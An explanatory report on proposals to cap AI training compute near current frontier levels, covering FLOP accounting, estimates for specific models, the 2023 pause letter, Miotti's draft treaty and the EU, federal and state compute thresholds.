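# Setting training-compute caps for AI near the level of present frontier models

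## What a training-compute cap limits, and where existing models fall

A training-compute cap forbids training an AI model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. People who propose such caps want to stop or delay AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They limit arithmetic because modern AI training takes an enormous amount of it, on specialised, expensive chips that governments might be able to track. The proposed caps range from about 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros) to 10^27 operations. At least one developer has probably used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train a single model, so most of that range is at or below what companies already do.

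### Operations, training and inference

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that OpenAI used 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP to train its language model GPT-2, released in 2019, and 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is nearly 10,000 times as much.

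FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 53,000 of these chips. A cap applies to the total, so a developer cannot get under it by training more slowly or on fewer machines.

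A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text, code or images through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the material better. Post-training is further training on narrower material, such as human ratings of answers or problems with checkable solutions. It turns the raw model into a usable assistant and can add abilities. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, which does not change the parameters. A training cap by itself does not limit inference or the number of training runs, so under a cap of 10^25, a developer could train fifty different models at 9 × 10^24 each.

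People disagree about which of this work belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because the measured relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training and because many outside developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. They also argue that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, adds little compute, usually about 1% and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. They wrote before reasoning models, so the 1% figure is weak support today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well.

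### Why limit compute and not capability

Proposals cap compute rather than dangerous capabilities because nobody can test a model before it exists, while a developer can estimate compute beforehand from the planned size of the model and the planned amount of data. For a standard language model, the rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that companies already make such estimates to budget for training runs.

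Two more advantages make a compute cap easier to enforce. The owner of a data center can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but the same developer could deliberately lower a benchmark score by a few points and lose almost nothing.

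The case for using training compute as a proxy for risk rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute lowers a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with broader ability, and broader ability with greater risk. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the main public database of AI training runs, estimated in 2024 that greater scale accounted for about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models. But Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk, since each of these relationships is only approximate. Abilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm an ability does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can respond. Compute becomes a less reliable proxy over time, because better training methods produce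 more capable models with the same number of operations.

### A prohibition and a reporting threshold

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify a regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the test results would then determine what else the developer must do. The European Union's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in roughly this way. Developers may still train models above a reporting threshold of this kind.

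Compute is a crude proxy for risk, but a cap bans every training run above the line, whatever tests of the model would have found. If a harmless model exceeds the line, a reporting threshold creates unnecessary paperwork, while a cap prevents the model from being trained. Heim and Koessler advise that, all else equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would prohibit every run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting figure, and would require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

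Both positions seem reasonable given their premises. Heim and Koessler are designing oversight for an industry they expect to continue, where a false alarm is a real drawback. Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. People who believe this will tolerate a great many false alarms, but others will find a ban at 10^24 very hard to justify.

### Models at each level

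Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. Its analysts estimate compute from parameter counts and data size where the developer gives them, or else from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Where neither is public, they infer compute from benchmark scores.

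The table groups models by the power of ten that their training compute has reached. Scher and colleagues' estimates at the 10^24 level draw on Epoch AI's data.

| Level | Model (developer, release) | Estimated FLOP | Source and date of estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek, May 2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Known training details |
| 10^24 | Qwen-2 (Alibaba, June 2024) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Known training details |
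| 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | about 4 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Epoch AI data |
| 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, August 2025) | about 5 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Epoch AI data |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Chips and length of run |
| 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Parameters and data |
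| 10^25 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Benchmark scores |
| 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Speculative |
| 10^26 | Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Chips and xAI statements |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Vague xAI statements |
| 10^27 | No published estimate | | | |

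DeepSeek made R1 by post-training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so V3 on its own comes in a little lower, at roughly 3 × 10^24.

There is no reliable public estimate of the training compute used for the closed flagship models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes one guess of around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. It reports that a search for firmer figures on recent models found none.

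The older figures also need some caution. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the true value. The GPT-4.5 figure looks doubtful because Epoch's note on Claude Opus 4 classes GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model by scale, yet Epoch's figures for the two differ sevenfold. The test also matters for the use of compute as a proxy for ability, because if DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with several times its compute, two models on opposite sides of a cap can be about equally able.

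### How long a run takes

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual yardstick for computing capacity. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 of them and that each does 10^15 useful FLOP every second. Together they do 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing each level by that speed gives:

- 10^24 FLOP: 10^4 seconds, or 2.8 hours
- 10^25 FLOP: 10^5 seconds, or 1.2 days
- 10^26 FLOP: 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days
- 10^27 FLOP: 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

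The assumed speed is optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4. Dividing the model's 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute by that chip time gives about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a little over half the assumed rate, though both inputs are uncertain. At that speed, the same 100,000 chips would need about two days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 205 days to reach 10^27.

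Epoch AI puts the cost of the Grok 4 run at $490 million. Scaling in proportion, a run of 10^27 would cost about $1 billion, one of 10^25 about $10 million, and one of 10^24 about $1 million. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated $7 million for 10^25, using a rental price they called optimistic. These figures leave out staff and the experiments that come before the final run. A lower cap would mean policing far more organisations, since only a handful of companies could afford to break a cap of 10^27, but a very large number of organisations could afford to break one of 10^24.

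A large enough data center could also exceed a training-compute cap quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s per H100, the whole site would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in under eight days.

### Why the number format matters

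Chips compute faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. Those numbers are less precise, but AI training tolerates low precision well. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit. The 10^15 useful FLOP/s above is therefore about equal to the chip's full rated speed in 16-bit, or about half its rated speed in 8-bit.

A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can record twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same number of days. If a cap counted only 16-bit equivalents, weighting each operation by its number of bits, 10^25 operations in 8-bit would count as 5 × 10^24, and the same number in 32-bit as 2 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues count both 16-bit equivalents and raw operations, and apply the higher figure. Under their rule, 8 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit count as 1.6 × 10^24 and exceed their cap, while 8-bit operations count in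 full because the raw count is higher.

The count is also ambiguous for chips that multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI counts that step as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they quote chip speeds, and counting it as one would halve the total. Heim and Koessler don't think measurement details are critical while the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. That seems right for a reporting threshold. Under a cap, though, developers would plan their runs to finish just short of the limit, so counting the step as one FLOP instead of two would let them use twice as much compute.

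Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* cites lower-precision arithmetic as one reason the power needed for frontier training has grown more slowly than compute, so part of the historical growth in FLOP reflects operations that each use less energy.

### How fast the largest runs are growing

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year. The estimate fits individual models fairly well. In 2024, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, to the month of GPT-4's release. Growth of four times a year gave 10^25 FLOP, growth of five times gave 3 × 10^25, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, growth averaged about 4.3 times a year.

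Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, is one doubling short of 10^27. On the central trend, the largest run would pass 10^27 around December 2025, 5.2 months after Grok 4's release. The interval moves that date by only a few weeks either way. The trend reaches nearly 4 × 10^27 by October 2026, but no published estimate confirms that any developer has reached even 10^27. Companies may have passed it without disclosing it, or the largest runs may have fallen behind the trend, and the public evidence doesn't settle which. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question, opened in September 2025, on whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. It will resolve on developers' statements or, failing those, on Epoch AI's estimates, so silence from the companies could delay the answer.

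Training compute may not keep growing this fast. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening their runs. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the largest runs can't outgrow the chip supply indefinitely, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5 times a year, compared with about 5 times for the largest runs.

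Even slower growth would put many more models above any fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These counts treat all versions that a developer post-trains from one base model as a single model. If many models exceed a reporting threshold, a regulator can raise it, as Epoch AI suggests. A government can't do the same with a cap meant to hold capability down, because raising the cap would permit the training runs it was meant to prevent.

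## The 2023 calls to stop at GPT-4's level and the first draft treaty

The first widely noticed demand to halt AI at the level of an existing model came in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

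The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer. If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems would continue.

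The letter contains no FLOP figure. OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4, and the 2.1 × 10^25 that people now use is an outside estimate. "More powerful" could also mean either "trained with more compute" or "more capable", and a lab with better algorithms could train a more capable model using less compute than GPT-4 took. The two readings would rarely cover different models during a six-month pause, but they would do so more often the longer a limit lasted.

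The letter discusses compute in response to OpenAI's suggestion that advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The signatories replied that this point had arrived. A limit on growth is weaker than a cap, because each training run may still be larger than the last.

No major developer paused in response, and the six months ended in September 2023. Governments showed little interest in a moratorium. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported on 29 March that the British government had promised that day to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", while the European Union was still negotiating its AI rules. By July 2025 xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 24 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

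The letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a different demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. This limit is based on what a system can do, not on a reference model that can go out of date, as GPT-4 has. But a regulator can't tell from a training plan whether a system would cross it.

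### Yudkowsky's ceiling that moves down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, he argued that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

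As part of the moratorium, he wanted a ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower that ceiling over the years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms.

The second half of that request is for a falling cap. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and researchers find a method that needs half as much compute for the same result. A developer can then stay under the cap and build a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Halving the cap to 5 × 10^24 FLOP restores the old limit on capability. An indefinite moratorium needs some correction of this kind, because the permitted models would keep improving under a fixed cap.

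Yudkowsky gave no starting number or rate of decline, and he did not explain who would measure the gains in efficiency. Those are the hard parts of the idea, though a magazine article would not usually cover them. According to a reader's comment on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the article came up at a White House press briefing. No government acted on it.

### MAGIC: one permitted developer

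*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed that one international facility be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute.

They proposed two compute thresholds. Training runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would need national oversight, with reporting and regular audits. States would by default prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold". A footnote proposed that cloud companies block training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which they called appropriate given the compute used by frontier models at the time. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have already used about 20 times that amount, so the proposed limit was well below the frontier.

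Cloud companies would do much of the enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that nearly all AI developers rent from these companies, which already track the size of customers' jobs. Member states would later add a register of AI chips and export controls against countries that stayed outside the treaty. To show that there were few actors to watch, they cite Lennart Heim's remark that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble the compute for a state-of-the-art model. Far more organisations could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, however.

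The proposal treats compute as a good proxy for capability only until algorithmic progress makes training much more efficient, and says the consortium should then lower the threshold. It also notes that a compute threshold "may become unviable" if advanced models become small and cheap to build.

Hausenloy and colleagues also saw a risk in the consortium's own safety research. The consortium would look for ways to reach a given level of capability with smaller opaque models, because smaller ones should be easier to understand. If those methods leaked, other people could apply them to the largest models and get much stronger systems. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. A leak would also make the cap less effective at limiting developers outside the consortium, so the consortium, which would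 be in charge of the threshold, could itself create the need to lower it.

The paper proposing the draft treaty set aside political feasibility. It described a path in which the United States and a few other countries would start with national moratoriums, which would then lead to a treaty. No country imposed a moratorium.

### Where 10^24 came from

*Taking control* (Miotti 2023), a paper for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, gives the fullest defence of the number. It recommends a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". That comparison fits the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022 on a successor to GPT-3, but not the version that ran on GPT-4.

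Several arguments lead up to the number:

- In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s.
- GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 88th on the LSAT, the admission test for law schools.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thought human-level systems might come within two to three years.
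- New algorithms keep making AI more powerful at a given level of compute.
- The vast majority of AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP.

These reasons, if accepted, support acting soon and choosing a low limit, but they don't justify 10^24 over, say, 3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^24. The number looks like a round figure somewhat below the frontier. That may have been the best anyone could do in 2023, since nobody knew then, or knows now, how much compute a dangerous system would take. Miotti treats it as a starting point and leaves the consortium to choose the initial threshold and keep it up to date.

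A ceiling on training compute blocks harmless work if it is too low and lets dangerous work through if it is too high. He mistakenly reverses these risks, writing that AGI could emerge outside the consortium if the threshold is too low and that some safe development would be delayed if it is too high.

Under his ambitious timetable, the United States or Britain would adopt a national cap at once. Six months after the British summit, a second summit would present a treaty, and within twelve months, by November 2024, most of the major AI powers would have signed it. In support he cited polls, including a British one commissioned by his campaign group, ControlAI, in which 74% thought the government should stop AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. None of the poll questions he reports was about limiting compute.

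Miotti had also said before the summit that he would judge it "insufficient" if governments endorsed voluntary measures and let developers keep scaling up. That is roughly what happened. Governments discussed catastrophic risk at the summit in November 2023, and companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the next one, in Seoul in May 2024. Governments did not agree on a limit on training at either summit.

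### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" with fourteen articles, which borrows some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft appeared in November 2023. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published his own proposal that month, for a cap at about GPT-4's level, and in 2025 he proposed one of 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits the draft to both Miotti and Akash Wasil.

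The core is Article II, which sets two limits:

- Above the **Moratorium Threshold**, initially 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems, civilian or military.
- Between that line and the **Danger Threshold**, initially 10^21 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. The examples include information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and audits by third parties.

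A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever the compute. Since nobody can measure in advance whether a system will reach human level, the treaty would in practice have to rely mostly on its compute limits to prevent such systems.

States would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, and would negotiate a protocol for independent inspections. They would also practise emergency responses, such as stopping a training run just before or after it exceeds the cap, or cutting off access to a model already on the market. Reports of suspected violations would go to the UN Security Council.

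The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second country ratified it, so two countries could have created a "global" cap that bound none of the leading developers. A member could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty doesn't limit how much hardware a country may own, so a government that planned to leave could lawfully build data centers during the notice period and start a prohibited run the day after it ended. With 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about three hours.

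### What the treaty would have done to GPT-4 and other models

GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 21 times the Moratorium Threshold. Because Article II covers possession and use as well as training, and doesn't exempt existing systems, OpenAI would have had to withdraw and delete GPT-4 in any country that joined, and customers there could not have used it lawfully. The open letter would have left GPT-4 on the market and stopped only its successors. Although the two documents date from the same period, the treaty would have returned AI to a level between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

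How far GPT-4 exceeded the limit depends on a definition in Article I. The treaty counts "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations", but AI developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the treaty has no rule for converting them. Under a literal reading, a 16-bit run would contain almost no countable operations and could be any size. A more sensible reading would weight each operation by its number of bits, so that two 16-bit operations count as one. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly in 16-bit, as was usual then, its total would be about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, or 10 times the limit.

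The table applies both ways of counting to several models, using the compute estimates from the previous section and assuming 16-bit training throughout.

| Model (release) | Training FLOP | Every operation counts in full | 16-bit operations count as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.3 × 10^21 | Regulated | Regulated |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Regulated | Regulated |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | At the limit | Regulated, at half the limit |
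| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | Banned, 3 times over | Banned, 1.5 times over |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Banned, 21 times over | Banned, about 10 times over |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Banned, 500 times over | Banned, 250 times over |

The counting rule makes no difference for GPT-4 or Grok 4, but it can determine whether a run near the limit is legal. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, done entirely in 8-bit, would count as 7.5 × 10^23 and be legal, whereas the rule Scher and colleagues use would count it in full and ban it.

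The Danger Threshold is very low. GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote fluent but often incoherent text, is above it on either count. One A100 chip running at full speed in 16-bit would perform 10^21 operations in a little over five weeks, which would cost about $1,000 at Grok 4's cost per operation. University groups, small companies and anyone who used their models would need to document their safeguards. Miotti gives no reason for the figure, which fits badly with his claim in October that most AI development would go on as before.

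The ban on possession would now be very hard to enforce. Since 2023 Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the parameters of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Anyone who downloaded a copy would be in breach. The treaty's monitoring is aimed at large concentrations of chips, so it wouldn't detect a copy of a model on a hard disk.

### How the treaty's limits would change

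Article III schedules a conference in Geneva one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least yearly after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The stated reason is that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time" because of better algorithms and other advances, such as better ways of instructing a finished model. Miotti's summary goes further and states that the thresholds will need to come down.

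The article commits states only to a review, with no formula for a new threshold, no method for measuring algorithmic progress and no voting rule. If the members disagreed, the limit would presumably stay at 10^24 while the models it permitted grew more capable. Disagreement seems likely, since a country whose companies were doing well just under the limit would have a strong reason to block a cut. Yearly reviews are reasonable for such a fast-moving field, but leaving the limit unchanged by default favours whoever wants a looser cap.

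As a remedy, Article VI commits states to negotiate the creation of an international agency that would adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. It would also do the research on powerful systems, so it would in effect be judging its own work. The treaty would take effect without the agency, because the article requires only good-faith negotiations.

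The ban on possession makes lowering the threshold more drastic than it first appears. Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the next conference halves the limit to 5 × 10^23. The model is now above the line, and the company may no longer own it. Whether that makes sense depends on why the limit fell:

1. If researchers found a more efficient training algorithm, the old model is no more dangerous than it was the year before, and only new models need a tighter limit.
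2. If they found a prompting technique that makes existing models more capable, the old model really has become more dangerous, and banning it follows from the treaty's logic.

Miotti lists both causes together and sets one threshold for both. A version that compared each model with the cap in force when it was trained, and dealt with prompting separately, would not force developers to delete unchanged models. Companies might also be less inclined to fight every reduction if they could keep their existing products.

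No government is known to have signed the treaty or adopted a compute cap. The draft has had more influence on later proposals than on governments. In 2025, Scher and colleagues chose the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, although the largest known training run was by then about 500 times that size. In 2023, GPT-4's run had been about 20 times the limit.

### A Narrow Path

In October 2024 Miotti and several colleagues published a much longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the first of its three phases, countries pass laws and set up regulators. In the second, they create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists develop ways to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

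Compute has a smaller role here than in the treaty. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) summarises the plan as a combination of several overlapping safeguards. Developers would need licences that depend on compute thresholds and would have to justify the safety of their systems. Regulators would also prohibit particular dangerous capabilities, including the ability to improve AI. If one safeguard fails, for instance because a compute threshold has become too high, the others might still catch a dangerous system.

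The group's licensing thresholds cover computing speed as well as total compute. In a policy brief describing a similar scheme, ControlAI proposes requiring a licence for any cloud provider or data center operating above 10^17 FLOP per second. At the 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip assumed earlier, that is about 100 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Licence holders would track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

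Such a site would need 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the cap on training fell to 10^23, it would reach the cap in fewer than 12 days. A smaller, unlicensed site with 20 chips would take about a year and seven months to break the higher cap, but only 58 days to break the lower one. A regulator who lowers the training cap therefore has to lower the licensing threshold as well, or more sites will be able to break the cap without anyone checking on them.

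The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would shut off one source of the efficiency gains that push a cap down, but human researchers could still find new algorithms. When the authors posted their summary online, one reader objected that regulating and monitoring large data centers does little to stop progress in algorithms. Another complained that the ban is too broad. In response to earlier criticism, the authors had limited it to "found systems", which a developer obtains through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. The reader pointed out that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

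Both objections seem right, but they call for opposite changes to the plan. To hold AI capability down for 20 years, a government would have to control research on algorithms or keep lowering the compute limit, possibly both, and either would affect many people who have no interest in building superintelligence. No country has adopted the plan.

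## Compute thresholds in EU and US law, and the 2026 pledges to slow training

Several governments have written reporting thresholds into law. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP, and the US federal and state thresholds are 10^26. A cap would also require deciding what computation to count and changing the number as the technology advances, and these laws are useful evidence on both problems.

### Europe: 10^25 FLOP and a presumption

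Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advises the Commission's research service on how to run this system. It recommends notification just before pre-training begins, once the developer has fixed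 the design and committed the chips. A cap would need notice at about the same time, because a regulator told only after the run could not prevent it.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold can contest the systemic-risk label by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users. These two provisions limit the damage from a badly placed threshold.

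Under the Act's preamble, training compute includes all computation meant to enhance a model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of extra training.

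The guidelines also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for counting as a general-purpose model at all. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick.

### The United States: 10^26, first federal and then state

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) had to report them too.

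The order contained no rule on fine-tuning. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out the following month.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same figure but makes clear that fine-tuning counts toward it. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The model would not be covered if only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024.

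SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, as the federal order did. Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a developer who trained partly in 8-bit integers could leave those operations out of its total.

Developers above California's compute threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, such risks include a foreseeable contribution to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage.

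New York's RAISE Act has a threshold of 10^26 as well. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

| Law | Threshold | Compute counted | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
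|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | All work meant to enhance the model before release, with fine-tuning | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Training, with no rule on fine-tuning | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | Public reports and incident reports; a safety framework from large companies | In force |
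| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Close to California's rule | Safety framework and incident reports | Starts January 2027 |

### Who may change the number

The EU has the most developed revision clause. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when that is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The steps are:

1. The Commission concludes that technical developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", have made the figure out of date.
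2. It consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act, a legal instrument that changes details of a law without reopening the whole text.
3. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and can extend that by three more.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

The clause doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, and its two examples seem to support opposite changes. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it lets more developers reach 10^25. Better algorithms look like a reason to lower it, because they let a developer get the same capability below 10^25.

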